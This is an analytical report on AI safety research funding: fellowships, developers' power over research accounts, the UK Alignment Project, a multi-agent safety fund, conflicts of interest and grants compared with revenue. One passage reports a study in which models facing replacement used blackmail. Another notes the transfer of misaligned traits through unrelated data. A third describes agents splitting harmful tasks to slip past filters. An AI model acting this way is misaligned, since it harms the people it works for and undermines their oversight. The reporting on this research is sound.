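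The researchers wrote questions, such as what kind of guidance a person was asking for, and Claude answered them for each conversation. The researchers received the resulting categories and percentages but never saw the conversations. The Stanford group found that in over half of the conversations, people gave Claude consequential tasks, meaning ones that affect other people or are hard to undo.

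Anthropic could review the findings only for user privacy, information that would help people break its rules, its own confidential information, and accuracy. Its agreements with the groups allow them to publish results the company finds inconvenient. The accuracy review is the most open to misuse, because a company can describe many unwelcome findings as inaccurate. Anthropic also altered or removed some categories that described how users got around its safeguards. It told the researchers which ones and why, and the changes affected less than 5% of each study.

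Another weakness of the method is that a badly worded question puts conversations in the wrong categories, and nobody can read the originals to catch the mistake. The groups first tested their questions on a public set of conversations, but those didn't match how people use Claude, and some questions that had worked well there gave misleading results on Claude conversations. Anthropic found the pilot slow and expensive to run and hasn't decided how far to expand it. Still, three groups got answers to their own questions from data they couldn't have bought with a grant.

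### Fellowships at Anthropic and OpenAI

Anthropic initially said it planned for 10 to 15 people to work for six months in its Fellows Program. By autumn 2026, the term was four months and, according to Anthropic, more than 200 fellows had taken part. Applicants don't need a doctorate, published papers or experience in machine learning.

According to *Anthropic Fellows Program*, a University of Chicago notice for its students, fellows get $3,850 a week in the US, £2,310 in the UK or 4,300 Canadian dollars in Canada. They also get about $15,000 a month for computing and a shared workspace in Berkeley or London. Over four months, a US fellow would get about $65,000 in stipend and $60,000 for computing. At those rates, 200 fellows would cost about $25 million, well over twice what the AI Safety Fund has awarded, even without counting mentors' time. Actual spending may differ because cohorts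 have varied in length and the computing budget could include Anthropic's own credits.

Over 65% of fellows have published work from the program. Anthropic earlier reported over 80% for a previous cohort. The drop could be because the larger program is less productive, or equally because recent fellows haven't finished writing.

Some of the fellows' papers are important. In one project, fellows put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies, where the models could send emails and read sensitive information. When faced with replacement or a conflict with their goals, some models from several developers took harmful actions, including blackmail. In another project, fellows found that a model can pass on a trait through data that seems unrelated to it. A "teacher" model with a preference for owls wrote sequences of numbers, and a "student" model trained on those numbers developed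 the same preference. Misaligned behavior also passed from teacher to student, even after strict filtering of the data, but only when both models came from the same base model.

Anthropic also uses some of its fellows' work. One fellow developed a way to block whole classes of jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's safeguards) from only a handful of examples, and this became a key part of the company's safeguards for models at its third safety level. Other fellows released a tool that outsiders can use to trace the internal steps supported models take toward an answer.

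OpenAI's Safety Fellowship is newer than Anthropic's, and its first cohort is still at work, so it's too early to compare their results. Fellows can work remotely or at Constellation, a research center in Berkeley. OpenAI listed safety evaluation, oversight of agents, privacy and serious misuse among its priorities. It planned to notify successful applicants by July 25, almost 12 weeks after the deadline. OpenAI didn't announce the size of the cohort or the amount of the stipend when it introduced the program.

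### Does mentored work count as external?

Fellows aren't employees, so their research is external by the usual definition. But Anthropic's mentors pitch the project ideas, and fellows choose among them and work out the details with the mentor. The projects must fit Anthropic's research priorities. A fellow who wanted to study whether the company follows its own safety policy would probably have trouble finding a mentor.

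Over 35% of fellows from past cohorts went on to work full-time at Anthropic. This is good for the field, since the program finds people without the usual credentials and gets them into safety jobs, but it is a problem for independence. A fellow who knows that a third of the group will get an offer has a reason to avoid embarrassing the people who make the offers, even if nobody pressures them.

The blackmail study is good evidence on the other side, because it made every developer's models look bad, including Anthropic's. Anthropic says fellows work mainly with open-source models and public APIs, so other researchers can often check their results. A newcomer may also learn more in four months with an experienced mentor than in a year alone, which is worth some loss of independence.

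It makes sense to count fellowships as training and as an extension of the company's own research, but not as outside scrutiny of the company. An individual project could still count as outside scrutiny if the fellow chose the question and could publish without the mentor's consent. A tally of developer funding should list fellowships separately.

Fellows can work with company mentors while depending less on the company. MATS, a nonprofit, runs a ten-week fellowship with mentors from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and independent groups. For autumn 2026, it offered $5,000 a month plus housing, meals and travel, and a computing budget of $8,000 a month. The stipend is much smaller than Anthropic's, but the nonprofit pays it, and a fellow can look for a mentor at another organization. A company could also give employee-level model access to a researcher paid by someone else. Anthropic has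 done this with at least one outside researcher, under confidentiality obligations. Such a researcher doesn't rely on the company for income and can study things no API customer can see, but the company can still end the access.

### Accounts that the company can close

Safety researchers often need to make a model misbehave, which can look exactly like misuse. OpenAI's suggested topics for its credits include how people could misuse its API and what kinds of red teaming would help. But grantees must still follow its usage policies, and the company advises researchers who lose their accounts to file an appeal.

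Anthropic has the same policy. Its science program tells red-teamers that they get no exemption and that the company acts when an organization's prompts reach a certain rate of violations. It also recommends that a research program with many members share one account, which means one person's jailbreak experiments could make all their colleagues lose access. A group that does red teaming should ask the company about separate accounts before starting, and save every output as it goes.

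Anthropic's *Usage Policy* lets the company warn users it suspects of a violation, or throttle, suspend or terminate their access. Companies need powers like these because it's hard to tell a biosecurity researcher from someone who wants to make a pathogen from a transcript alone, and anyone can claim to be a researcher.

Developers' power over access also discourages honest research. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research*, a policy brief from Stanford's Institute for Human-Centered AI, reviewed seven major AI companies and found their policies on independent evaluation inconsistent, opaque and burdensome. Researchers had to either wait for approval from access programs that didn't respond or risk losing their accounts for breaking the rules.

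In March 2024, researchers led by Shayne Longpre of MIT proposed a two-part remedy they called a safe harbor. In the legal part, companies promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith and follow reasonable rules, such as protecting users' privacy and reporting flaws responsibly. In the technical part, companies promise not to suspend those people's accounts. To keep impostors out, a company could let universities or other independent bodies vet researchers, or it could suspend suspicious accounts but give their owners a fair and quick appeal.

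Companies should make the legal promise because it places little burden on them. It doesn't oblige them to serve anyone, and it wouldn't protect a person planning an attack, because that person wouldn't be acting in good faith. The technical promise is harder to defend without vetting, especially now that models can give serious help with cyberattacks. But vetting by an outside body would deal with most of that risk, and it would also prevent a company from turning away a researcher because it disliked their last paper.

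Companies have since added more ways for outsiders to do testing with company approval. Cybersecurity and life science users can apply for adjusted safeguards through Anthropic's verification programs. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* offered up to $25,000 for a universal jailbreak, one that works across many topics, and gave participants early access to an unreleased safety system. OpenAI's cybersecurity grantees can get models that refuse fewer requests.

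These are improvements for the people who get in, but the company still decides who may test, and often what they may test for. The 2024 proposal was meant to protect researchers the company hasn't approved, and none of these programs does that. The credit programs don't either, since OpenAI offers grantees only an appeal and Anthropic holds its science grantees to the ordinary rules.

Even a government's access to a model can depend on the company's goodwill. Ticong (2026) reported in *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* that Anthropic had declined to let the UK AI Security Institute test Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, although the two had worked together before. Six weeks later, the UK government announced a biosecurity laboratory that will rely on Anthropic for up to £100 million in credits, access and support. Officials would be wise to get the access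 terms in writing, with a notice period long enough for the laboratory to move its work to another model.

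## Sharing a fund with governments and charities

The British government was already sharing a research fund with AI developers when it announced the biosecurity laboratory. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, opened this fund, the Alignment Project, in July 2025 to pay for research on keeping AI systems under human control. Companies, charities and other governments contribute to it.

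In a co-funded program, one organization usually runs the call for proposals. The others either pay into a common budget or pick projects from the shortlist and pay for them directly. Picking projects gives a donor much more control over which researchers get its money. The Alignment Project's rules allow both arrangements.

A developer that joins a shared fund doesn't have to run its own selection process. OpenAI chose AISI partly because AISI already had a grantmaking process under way and a large pool of expert-reviewed proposals. The company also becomes publicly associated with a government, which probably helps its reputation more than another grant call of its own would.

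Through a shared fund, the government can support more research than its own budget allows. It also hopes to speed up the use of AI. In the UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development*, AI minister Kanishka Narayan called trust one of the biggest barriers to adoption and said that alignment research tackles it directly. A charity with a small staff can support technical work that it couldn't evaluate alone. Researchers can reach a dozen funders with one application.

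### The first round in numbers

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) started the fund with over £15 million. In February 2026 it added £12 million and announced the first winners, according to its *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. AISI had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and shortlisted 101 applications. The 60 winning projects came from only eight countries.

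At most 7.5% of applicants therefore won a grant, a little below the rate in the AI Safety Fund's second round. Only about one in eight applicants reached the shortlist, but 59% of those shortlisted won a grant.

The £27 million averages £450,000 across 60 projects, or about $600,000 each, which is about 50% more than the AI Safety Fund's average award. But some of the £27 million may not be cash. Boston University's *Andrea Lincoln appointed to expert advisory board* (2025) quotes a launch announcement that offered up to £5 million in computing. If the total included the full £5 million, the average cash amount falls to about £367,000. For-profit companies could also receive venture capital in exchange for shares, and any such money is an investment, not a grant.

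Individual awards can be far from the average, as the Canadian projects show. *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative* (Brooks, 2026) describes four projects that the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research (CIFAR) supports through its own program as part of the coalition. Each gets C$165,000 (roughly £90,000) for one year, with a possible second year. The total is C$660,000 for the first year, or C$1.32 million over two years if all four continue. The C$1 million in the headline matches neither total, though it may include computing or assume that only some projects continue.

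The February announcements described the £27 million as available. By August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI)'s project website, *The Alignment Project*, described it as awarded. Awarded money has not necessarily been paid, because recipients normally get it monthly in arrears, after reporting on agreed milestones. AISI recommended that projects last 6 to 24 months, so if the longest ones began in early 2026, the last payments will come in 2028.

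Payment in arrears protects the funders, since they can stop paying for a project that has failed. But it is hard on a small nonprofit, which must cover a month or more of salaries from its own reserves. AISI may make one advance payment in exceptional cases, so a group without savings should ask for this before it signs.

### What each developer gave

| Developer | Joined | Sum | Form |
|---|---|---|---|
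| Amazon Web Services | July 2025 | Up to £5 million, if it supplies all the computing | Cloud computing |
| Anthropic | July 2025 | Not stated | Not stated |
| OpenAI | February 2026 | £5.6 million ($7.5 million) | Grant |
| Microsoft | February 2026 | Not stated, about £6.4 million at most | Not stated |

OpenAI supplied about 21% of the fund's £27 million and 47% of the £12 million added in February. Microsoft gave at most the rest of the February money, and probably less, because four other partners joined at the same time: an Australian government institute, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Sympatico Ventures and Renaissance Philanthropy.

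The launch guidance names Amazon Web Services, Amazon's cloud computing business, as the source of the computing. AISI later mentioned other providers, so Amazon's contribution could be less than £5 million. Anthropic's gift could be cash, model credits or both.

OpenAI and Amazon together account for at most £10.6 million, or 39% of the fund. The developers' full share could be higher, because that figure leaves out Anthropic and Microsoft. AISI could clarify this by publishing a table of what each partner gave and in what form. It should also publish the government's contribution, since a fund that gets a fifth of its money from companies can survive losing them more easily than one that gets half.

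### How AISI chose the projects

The rules for the first round are in the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* and a set of answers to applicants' questions, the UK AI Security Institute's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Selection had five steps:

1. Applicants submitted an expression of interest by September 10, 2025. It had up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on deliverables and 200 on the budget. AISI checked that each applicant was eligible and passed basic financial and legal checks.
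2. AISI's research sponsors, who are specialists in the field, judged the eligible proposals on relevance, feasibility, innovation, actionability and the team's capacity. A proposal had to pass all five tests.
3. Each shortlisted team worked with a sponsor for three or four weeks on its methods, plan and budget, then submitted a full application.
4. Expert reviewers assessed the full applications. Sponsors could not sit on this panel, because they might favor the teams they had helped.
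5. A selection board, which AISI elsewhere calls a moderation board, made the funding decisions.

Keeping sponsors off the final panel is a good rule for other funds to copy. It lets applicants get frank advice from a sponsor who knows the field, without that sponsor later judging a proposal they helped to shape. AISI also published its answers to applicants' questions, so nobody gained an advantage by knowing whom to ask.

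The second step was the weakest because it was so fast. AISI planned to announce the shortlist a week after the deadline. Reading 800 expressions of interest for 20 minutes each would take about 270 hours, or a full week for seven people. A proposal from an unfamiliar field could easily fail a quick reading, although bringing in new fields was one of the fund's aims. The roughly 700 teams that AISI rejected at this stage got no individual feedback.

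Under the "actionability" test, applicants also had to consider how their work fitted "industry or regulatory needs" for developing and deploying AI safely. This requirement is reasonable for research that companies will have to adopt, but it could count against a project whose likely conclusion is that companies should not deploy something.

The winning projects are more theoretical than those of the AI Safety Fund. Economists Dirk Bergemann of Yale and Stephen Morris of MIT are studying how rules and incentives affect AI systems, including what happens when a designer makes a system forget things. Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose results follow a known probability distribution, which could make it easier to predict what kind of model training will produce.

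In Canada, Bei Jiang of the University of Alberta is working on failures too rare for ordinary testing to catch. If a model fails once in ten million conversations, a test of 100,000 has a 99% chance of finding no failures, but a product that handles a billion a day would still fail about 100 times daily. Jiang plans to estimate such risks with statistical tools for rare events.

### Did OpenAI's money affect the choice?

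OpenAI said its gift would not influence the existing selection process but would pay for more projects that had already passed review. The dates support this. Full applications were due on October 15, 2025, AISI planned to decide by November 19, and OpenAI announced its gift three months later.

At the average grant size, £5.6 million pays for about 12 projects. If AISI had already ranked the proposals, OpenAI's gift would have extended funding from about the top 48 projects to the top 60. In that case, OpenAI would have had no effect on any proposal's rank, and its statement would be accurate.

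But the guidance lets each funder in the coalition "review and score applications according to their own criteria" before the final decisions. So Anthropic and Amazon, which were there from the start, could have favored some projects over others, and OpenAI could have chosen 12 favorites from the shortlist instead of paying for the next 12 in the ranking. There is no public evidence that any of the three did this. The permission may exist mainly for partners such as CIFAR, which can support only Canadian work, or for venture investors, which need a company to invest in.

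Information on which partner paid for each project and whether any developer scored proposals would settle the question. AISI is part of a government department, so anyone can request it under freedom of information law, though officials may withhold some details as commercially sensitive. A researcher has no such right to information about a grant program inside OpenAI or Anthropic. This is one of the best arguments for having a public body run the fund.

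Applicants should ask the same questions, because the terms can vary with the funder. AISI told them it would decide any limits on publication case by case, depending on the funder and the project. Recipients own what they invent, but they give the Alignment Project a free worldwide license that it can pass on to others, and the summary of the terms does not exclude developers.

AISI also tests the donors' models, and it relies on the companies for access before release. Anthropic has backed the fund since the launch but declined that access for Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, so its donation didn't guarantee cooperation. Still, AISI has two reasons to avoid offending the companies, because it needs both money and access from them. UK Research and Innovation, the country's main public research funder, is already in the coalition and doesn't test models. It would be a more independent administrator,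 although it would have to borrow AISI's specialists to judge the proposals.

### The precedent of Amazon and the National Science Foundation

American academics had a similar argument in 2019 over a program on fairness in AI that the US National Science Foundation (NSF) started with Amazon. The NSF is a government agency that funds much of the country's university research. It and Amazon were each to give up to $10 million over three years. The NSF chose the winners through its usual peer review, and Amazon had no role in selecting them. This rule was stricter than the one in the Alignment Project's guidance.

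Yochai Benkler, a law professor at Harvard, objected in the journal *Nature*. He argued that the NSF was lending Amazon the legitimacy of its review process for very little money. The first call was worth $7.6 million, about 0.03% of what Amazon had spent on research and development the year before. Benkler also thought that public research should counterbalance industry-funded research, and that it could not do so if industry helped fund it and frame its questions.

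The objection was stronger because the program funded research on fairness, which could show that Amazon's products discriminated. Amazon was then disputing an outside study that found its facial analysis software made more mistakes with darker-skinned women. The company had also helped decide whether the program would exist and what it would cover.

Benkler's point about legitimacy applies to the Alignment Project too, since OpenAI got its name in a government press release about safe AI by giving £5.6 million. His point about the counterweight applies less, because the donors want a solution to alignment for their own models, so their interests are closer to the public's than Amazon's were on fairness. Those interests diverge when a researcher finds that a donor's main safety method doesn't work, or that nobody should build the next model yet. Keeping the donors out of peer review doesn't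 help if no call for proposals covers such work.

### The advisers and their ties

Seven people advise the Alignment Project. The government's list gives their main jobs:

| Adviser | Position on the government's list | Other relevant tie |
|---|---|---|
| Yoshua Bengio | Université de Montréal and Mila | Founder of LawZero, which won a grant |
| Zico Kolter | Carnegie Mellon University | Chairs OpenAI's safety committee |
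| Shafi Goldwasser | Simons Institute, UC Berkeley | |
| Andrea Lincoln | Boston University | |
| Buck Shlegeris | Redwood Research | Redwood helped investigate OpenAI's July 2026 incident |
| Sydney Levine | Google DeepMind | |
| Marcelo Mattar | New York University | |

Kolter's tie to OpenAI is the most important one, and neither the government's list nor the project's website mentions it. According to the OpenAI Foundation, he chairs its board's Safety and Security Committee, which governs safety and security practices across the company. He was an adviser to the Alignment Project at its launch, seven months before OpenAI became a donor, so he didn't get the position through OpenAI's donation. His job at OpenAI is also to oversee the company, which gives him a different outlook from someone who sells its products. But readers of the list should know that one adviser helps govern the largest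 known corporate donor.

Levine's employer, Google, does not back the fund. The project's website lists Levine as a visiting scientist and marks the entry "TBC", so the exact position may not have been settled when AISI wrote the entry.

The clearest potential conflict of interest involves LawZero, the nonprofit that Bengio founded, rather than a developer. LawZero received one of the 60 grants for its work on Scientist AI, a system in which one part proposes hypotheses and another checks them. LawZero trains the checker to pursue goals of its own as little as possible. AISI named Bengio as LawZero's founder when it announced the award. It also promised to consider conflicts of interest from the first review onward, but it hasn't said whether Bengio had any part in the decision.

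How much these ties matter depends on what the advisers do. The project's website describes them as guiding its "direction and research focus", while the government's press release describes them as leading it. Neither mentions scoring proposals, and the rules give the final decisions to a selection board whose members AISI hasn't named. The advisers therefore seem to influence which subjects the fund covers more than who wins grants. Influence over subjects can be more valuable to a donor, because a question left out of the call for proposals won't produce awkward results. AISI could address most of these concerns by publishing each adviser's paid and governing roles and the names of the selection board's members.

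### The second round that didn't open

In February 2026, the government and AISI said a second round would open that summer. By August, according to the project's website, applications were closed and AISI was "unlikely to run a similar program in 2026". AISI expected to run other academic grant programs instead and referred readers to its general grants page.

AISI gave no reason, so any explanation is a guess. The most likely one is a lack of money. The February additions went to the first round, and the website describes the full £27 million as awarded, so a second round would need new pledges. The workload may also have played a part, since AISI had to give 101 teams several weeks of expert help.

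The change matters most to the 740 or so teams that AISI turned down. AISI had told them they could revise their proposals and apply again in a later round, and some may have kept a project on hold for the summer. The institute's grants page has listed its Challenge Fund, an older program with awards of £50,000 to £200,000. Even the largest of these awards is less than half the average Alignment Project grant.

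A co-funded program is especially prone to this kind of gap because each partner has its own budget year and priorities, and one partner's hesitation can delay the others. An administrator that isn't sure of the money for a second round should describe that round as a hope, or wait for signed pledges before giving a date.

### A fund for risks among many AI agents

On June 11, 2026, Google DeepMind announced a funding call worth up to $10 million with four partners: Schmidt Sciences, Eric Schmidt's science philanthropy; the Cooperative AI Foundation, a British charity; the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder; and Google.org, Google's charitable arm. According to Google DeepMind's *Investing in multi-agent AI safety research* (2026), most safety tests examine one model at a time, although millions of agents from different companies may soon negotiate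 and trade with one another.

A group of agents can be dangerous even if each one passes its own test. Someone could split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces and give one to each agent, so that none of them triggers a safety filter. Agents acting as sellers could also learn to keep prices high without anyone telling them to. The call invites researchers to build realistic test environments, study how groups of agents behave, strengthen the systems agents use to identify and trust each other, and find ways to monitor and control large groups.

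Researchers could apply for up to $300,000 or for $300,000 to $1 million, over one or two years. The budget would cover ten grants of $1 million or about 33 of $300,000. Applications closed in August, and the partners expected to announce awards in autumn 2026. Two of the five partners belong to Google, but its share of the funding is unknown because the partners haven't said how much each is contributing.

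Schmidt's philanthropies also gave to the Alignment Project, the AI Safety Fund and OpenAI's Superalignment grants, and ARIA supports the Alignment Project. The donor lists are long, but a few organizations appear on several of them. A researcher who loses the trust of one of these organizations could find it harder to get grants from several funds.

### Who wrote that call, and who reviews the proposals

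The partners issued the call jointly. Schmidt Sciences' *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World* names three papers that inspired it, one each from Google DeepMind, ARIA and the Cooperative AI Foundation. So the partners openly drew on a developer's own research in setting the agenda.

Google's interest is easiest to see in the section on infrastructure. It names A2A, a protocol Google originally developed to let agents communicate, as an example of a fast-growing technology, and warns that such protocols tend to put usefulness ahead of security. Because widely used protocols are hard to replace, the partners want researchers to test and strengthen existing ones. That argument is sound, and the partners are inviting criticism of Google's own work. But it also means grantees may improve a protocol Google created, while a proposal to replace it would be harder to get funded.

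The call excludes many subjects, including the safety of single agents, purely conceptual or policy work, and technical remedies for unequal access to powerful agents and the concentration of power. The last subject concerns companies like Google. The partners say it belongs to a separate research agenda, and every call needs limits, but researchers who study it will have to look for a funder with no stake in the findings.

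When selecting projects, reviewers ask whether companies would probably solve the problem without a grant, and they favor work that the market would neglect. This helps keep charitable money from paying for a company's product development. OpenAI and Anthropic could have used the same test in their research calls.

Schmidt Sciences runs the application process, but the parties supporting the call consider the proposals, according to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Scaling AI Safety for a Multi-Agent World*. Google DeepMind could therefore help choose the winners. The call lists no outside reviewers and includes no commitment to keep the developer out of the decision. As described, this fund is less independent than the Alignment Project, where a government body at least organizes the review.

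The partner that pays for a project can add its own conditions. Schmidt Sciences typically gives money as a series of one-year gifts that depend on progress, limits overhead to 10% and doesn't claim ownership of the results. Google's terms could be quite different. An applicant can't know which partner will pay, so a university should ask for the terms as soon as it learns it has won, before hiring anyone.

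### Developer staff on a charity's board

The Cooperative AI Foundation looks like the partner most independent of the companies. It is a charity, and nearly all its income in 2024 came from a philanthropic funder, Macroscopic Ventures. But employees of several developers have sat on its board:

| Trustee | Employer | Time on the board |
|---|---|---|
| Allan Dafoe | Google DeepMind | Chair until May 2025, later listed as a trustee |
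| Thore Graepel | Google DeepMind | Joined in October 2025 |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Among the founding trustees, still listed after October 2025 |
| Dario Amodei | Anthropic | Resigned in March 2025 |

The dates come mainly from the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Trustees' Report and Financial Statements for the Year Ended 31 December 2024*. Amodei is Anthropic's chief executive. After Graepel joined, three of the six trustees listed on the foundation's website worked for Google DeepMind or Microsoft. Three of its seven advisers worked for Google DeepMind, one of whom also held a university post, and a fourth worked for OpenAI.

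An innocent reason for this is that much of the relevant expertise is inside companies, and a board without it might fund weaker research. Graepel, for example, was an author of two of the papers that started cooperative AI as a field (Norman and Hammond, 2025, *Thore Graepel Joins Board of Trustees*). The foundation's trustees are also unpaid volunteers.

The trustees have real power over grants, however. Under the rules in the 2024 accounts, a committee that includes outside advisers makes recommendations, and the trustees make the final decision on grants above £50,000. In 2024 the foundation approved three of more than 350 applications, for a total of £657,000, or an average of £219,000 each. Most awards in the multi-agent fund will probably be above £50,000 too.

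If the foundation uses the same rules for its share of the new fund, Dafoe and Graepel could vote on projects in a program that their employer helped design and helps fund. The Charity Commission's public entry, *Governance COOPERATIVE AI FOUNDATION*, shows that the charity has a policy on conflicts of interest, but not how the trustees apply it. When the foundation announces its awards, it could list who reviewed each project and which trustees recused themselves.

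## Measuring the grants against company revenue and philanthropic funding

OpenAI's $7.5 million gift to the Alignment Project paid for about 12 research projects. In the third quarter of 2026, the company took in that much revenue every hour and 40 minutes. The number of projects matters more to a researcher looking for a grant, but the comparison with revenue is a better measure of the donor's effort.

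### Putting a pledge on a fair basis

Announced sums often cover several years, while companies usually report revenue for a quarter or a year, so a comparison starts by dividing the pledge by the number of years the money should last. AISI recommended projects of 6 to 24 months, so OpenAI's gift comes to between $3.75 million and $7.5 million a year. The AI Safety Fund (AISF) has lasted three years and still has money left.

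Credits should be counted separately, so this comparison includes only $1 million of OpenAI's $2 million in policy grants and excludes the companies' £200 million for the UK biosecurity laboratory.

A tally of safety funding can easily count the same money twice. OpenAI's gift is already part of the Alignment Project's £27 million, so a tally that lists both is too high. Funders also give to one another. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2024 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2024) lists the grants recommended in a round paid for by Jaan Tallinn, one of the AI Safety Fund's donors, including $522,000 for Longview Philanthropy and $530,000 for the AI Risk Mitigation Fund. Both recipients make grants themselves. If they pass that money on, anyone who adds up all three funders' totals will count it twice.

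The last choice is which company figure to divide the grants by. Revenue is the easiest to find. Research spending is a closer match, since grants also buy research, but companies differ in how they separate research costs from the costs of running their products. Almazora (2026), in *Anthropic's landmark IPO filing shows 12-fold revenue jump, $518B compute bill*, reports that Anthropic spent $7.33 billion of its $12.65 billion in 2025 operating expenses on computing and infrastructure. Anthropic used that computing both to train new models and to answer customers' questions.

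Revenue is the main denominator here, with total spending as a check. Safety spending would be the best denominator in principle, but no accounting standard defines it. A filter that stops a chatbot from helping with a cyberattack, for example, is both safety work and a product feature. A company could also change its ratio a lot just by relabeling staff.

The calculation itself is short:

- Share of revenue = cash per year ÷ revenue per year
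- Hours of revenue = share of revenue × 8,760, the number of hours in a year

### The revenue figures

Of the two AI start-ups, Anthropic has the more reliable figures. On October 26 it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a US company needs before it sells shares to the public, and it added third-quarter results a week later. The quarterly accounts are unaudited, but a company is legally liable for false statements in a prospectus. *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* (Rijo, 2026) reports revenue of $16,956 million for the quarter, up from $1,382 million a year earlier. Four quarters at that level would come to $67.8 billion.

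OpenAI is still private, so its figure comes from a leak. *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that an unnamed person put third-quarter revenue at $10 billion, or $40 billion annualized. *OpenAI's Revenue Is Flattening Out Right When It Desperately Needs Growth* (Landymore, 2026) cites a higher annualized figure of $50 billion for the end of November. The table below uses $40 billion because OpenAI calculates the $50 billion figure partly by projecting how much customers will use its products.

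The two companies also count revenue differently. Anthropic is understood to book some sales through cloud platforms gross, including the platform's cut, while OpenAI books certain ones net (City AM, *Anthropic files for IPO as race with OpenAI heats up*). Nearly half of Anthropic's revenue comes through such platforms (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue*). If the platforms keep 20% (an assumption) and Anthropic books all those sales gross, its revenue would be about 10% lower on a net basis, which makes very little difference to the comparison with grants.

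Alphabet, Google's parent, reported revenue of just over $400 billion for 2025, and Microsoft reported about $282 billion for the year to June 2025. Both companies' revenue was growing, so their grants would be a slightly smaller share of more recent figures. Most of this revenue comes from advertising, office software and other businesses, so it is a better measure of what the companies can afford than of what they earn from AI.

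| Developer and program | Cash counted | Years | Cash per year | Share of revenue | Time to earn it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, Superalignment Fast Grants | $10 million, including Schmidt's part | 1 | $10 million | 0.025% | 2.2 hours |
| OpenAI, Alignment Project | $7.5 million | 2 | $3.75 million | 0.009% | 49 minutes |
| OpenAI, mental health grants | Up to $2 million | 1 | $2 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
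| OpenAI, network on AI and children | $2 million | 1 (assumed) | $2 million | 0.005% | 26 minutes |
| OpenAI, policy grants | $1 million | 1 | $1 million | 0.003% | 13 minutes |
| OpenAI, AI Safety Fund | $1 million | 3 | $0.3 million | 0.001% | 4 minutes |
| Anthropic, AI Safety Fund | At most $9 million | 3 | $3 million | 0.004% | 23 minutes |
| Google, AI Safety Fund | At most $9 million | 3 | $3 million | 0.001% | 4 minutes |
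| Google, multi-agent fund | At most $10 million | 2 | $5 million | 0.001% | 7 minutes |
| Microsoft, AI Safety Fund | At most $9 million | 3 | $3 million | 0.001% | 6 minutes |
| Microsoft, Alignment Project | At most $8.6 million | 2 | $4.3 million | 0.002% | 8 minutes |

Each "at most" row assumes that one company gave all the money that nobody has traced to another donor, so the three $9 million entries can't all be true. Anthropic's gift to the Alignment Project and its payments for evaluations are missing because Anthropic hasn't published the amounts.

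The table also leaves out the OpenAI Foundation's grant commitments and Anthropic's October 2026 pledge of 5% of its shares. *Anthropic, OpenAI outline plans to share AI wealth with public* (Pollard and Grantham-Philips, 2026) describes both. These sums differ from those in the table because they depend on the value of company shares and cover much more than safety research.

Looking at a single program can understate a company's giving, so it's fairer to add up a whole year. OpenAI's cash programs for 2026 total $12.5 million: the Alignment Project gift, the mental health and policy grants, and the network on AI and children. Counting all of it in one year, which favors OpenAI, gives 0.031% of annual revenue, or 2.7 hours' worth. That would be 2.2 hours with revenue of $50 billion, and 3.7 hours with $30 billion, a cautious guess at what OpenAI will earn in calendar 2026. The total excludes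 stipends for its Safety Fellowship, but 50 fellows at Anthropic's rates would add only about 40 minutes.

The same calculation isn't possible for Anthropic. Its fellowships so far would equal a little over three hours of its revenue, but they should be counted separately.

### Old pledges and new revenue

Dividing a 2023 pledge by 2026 revenue is unfair to a company that has grown quickly. According to Almazora, Anthropic's revenue rose about twelvefold in 2025 to nearly $4.6 billion, so its 2024 revenue was about $380 million. If Anthropic gave the AI Safety Fund $9 million over three years, the yearly $3 million equaled 0.8% of its 2024 revenue, or almost three days' worth, compared with 23 minutes' worth by the third quarter of 2026.

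A gift that now looks trivial may have been a sacrifice for a young company. A stronger criticism of the developers is that the fund is still about $12 million and none of the four companies has announced a second contribution. A donor could make its contributions grow with the company by pledging a percentage of revenue instead of a fixed sum, although researchers would then receive less if revenue fell.

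### Revenue is not profit

A company with high revenue may have no money to spare. Landymore puts OpenAI's operating loss for a single quarter at $13.5 billion, and *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen* (Dina, 2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that the company is still far from profitability. Any money it gives away must, in effect, be raised from investors.

But the grants are too small for this to explain their size. Canceling all $12.5 million would have cut OpenAI's loss for that quarter by less than 0.1%. The grants also look smaller measured against spending than against revenue. A quarter with $10 billion of revenue and a $13.5 billion operating loss implies spending of $23.5 billion, or $94 billion a year. The year's grants are 0.013% of that, or about 70 minutes of spending.

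Anthropic is closer to breaking even. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports an operating loss of $567 million for the quarter, but an adjusted operating margin of 15%, which excludes share-based pay and charges for charitable donations. The company also had $146.6 billion in cash, short-term investments and available credit. Of its $80.7 billion net loss for the first half of the year, $72.4 billion was an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that convert into shares. Alphabet and Microsoft are very profitable, so the objection doesn't apply to them.

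Losses matter more for future grants. *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating after GPT-6.2's disappointing debut* (Forlini, 2026) covers the latest slowdown, and Landymore cites a report that OpenAI was having trouble completing a $20 billion funding round. A company under that pressure looks for spending it can cut without hurting a product, and outside grants are an obvious candidate. Anyone who relies on OpenAI for the second year of a project would be safer with a written commitment.

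### What charities and governments give

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is the most prominent philanthropic funder of AI safety. *Coefficient Giving's CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom* (Smith, 2026) reports that the organization is on track to give away $2 billion in 2026. That total is a poor guide to what safety researchers receive, because it covers every cause the organization supports, including global health and farm animal welfare.

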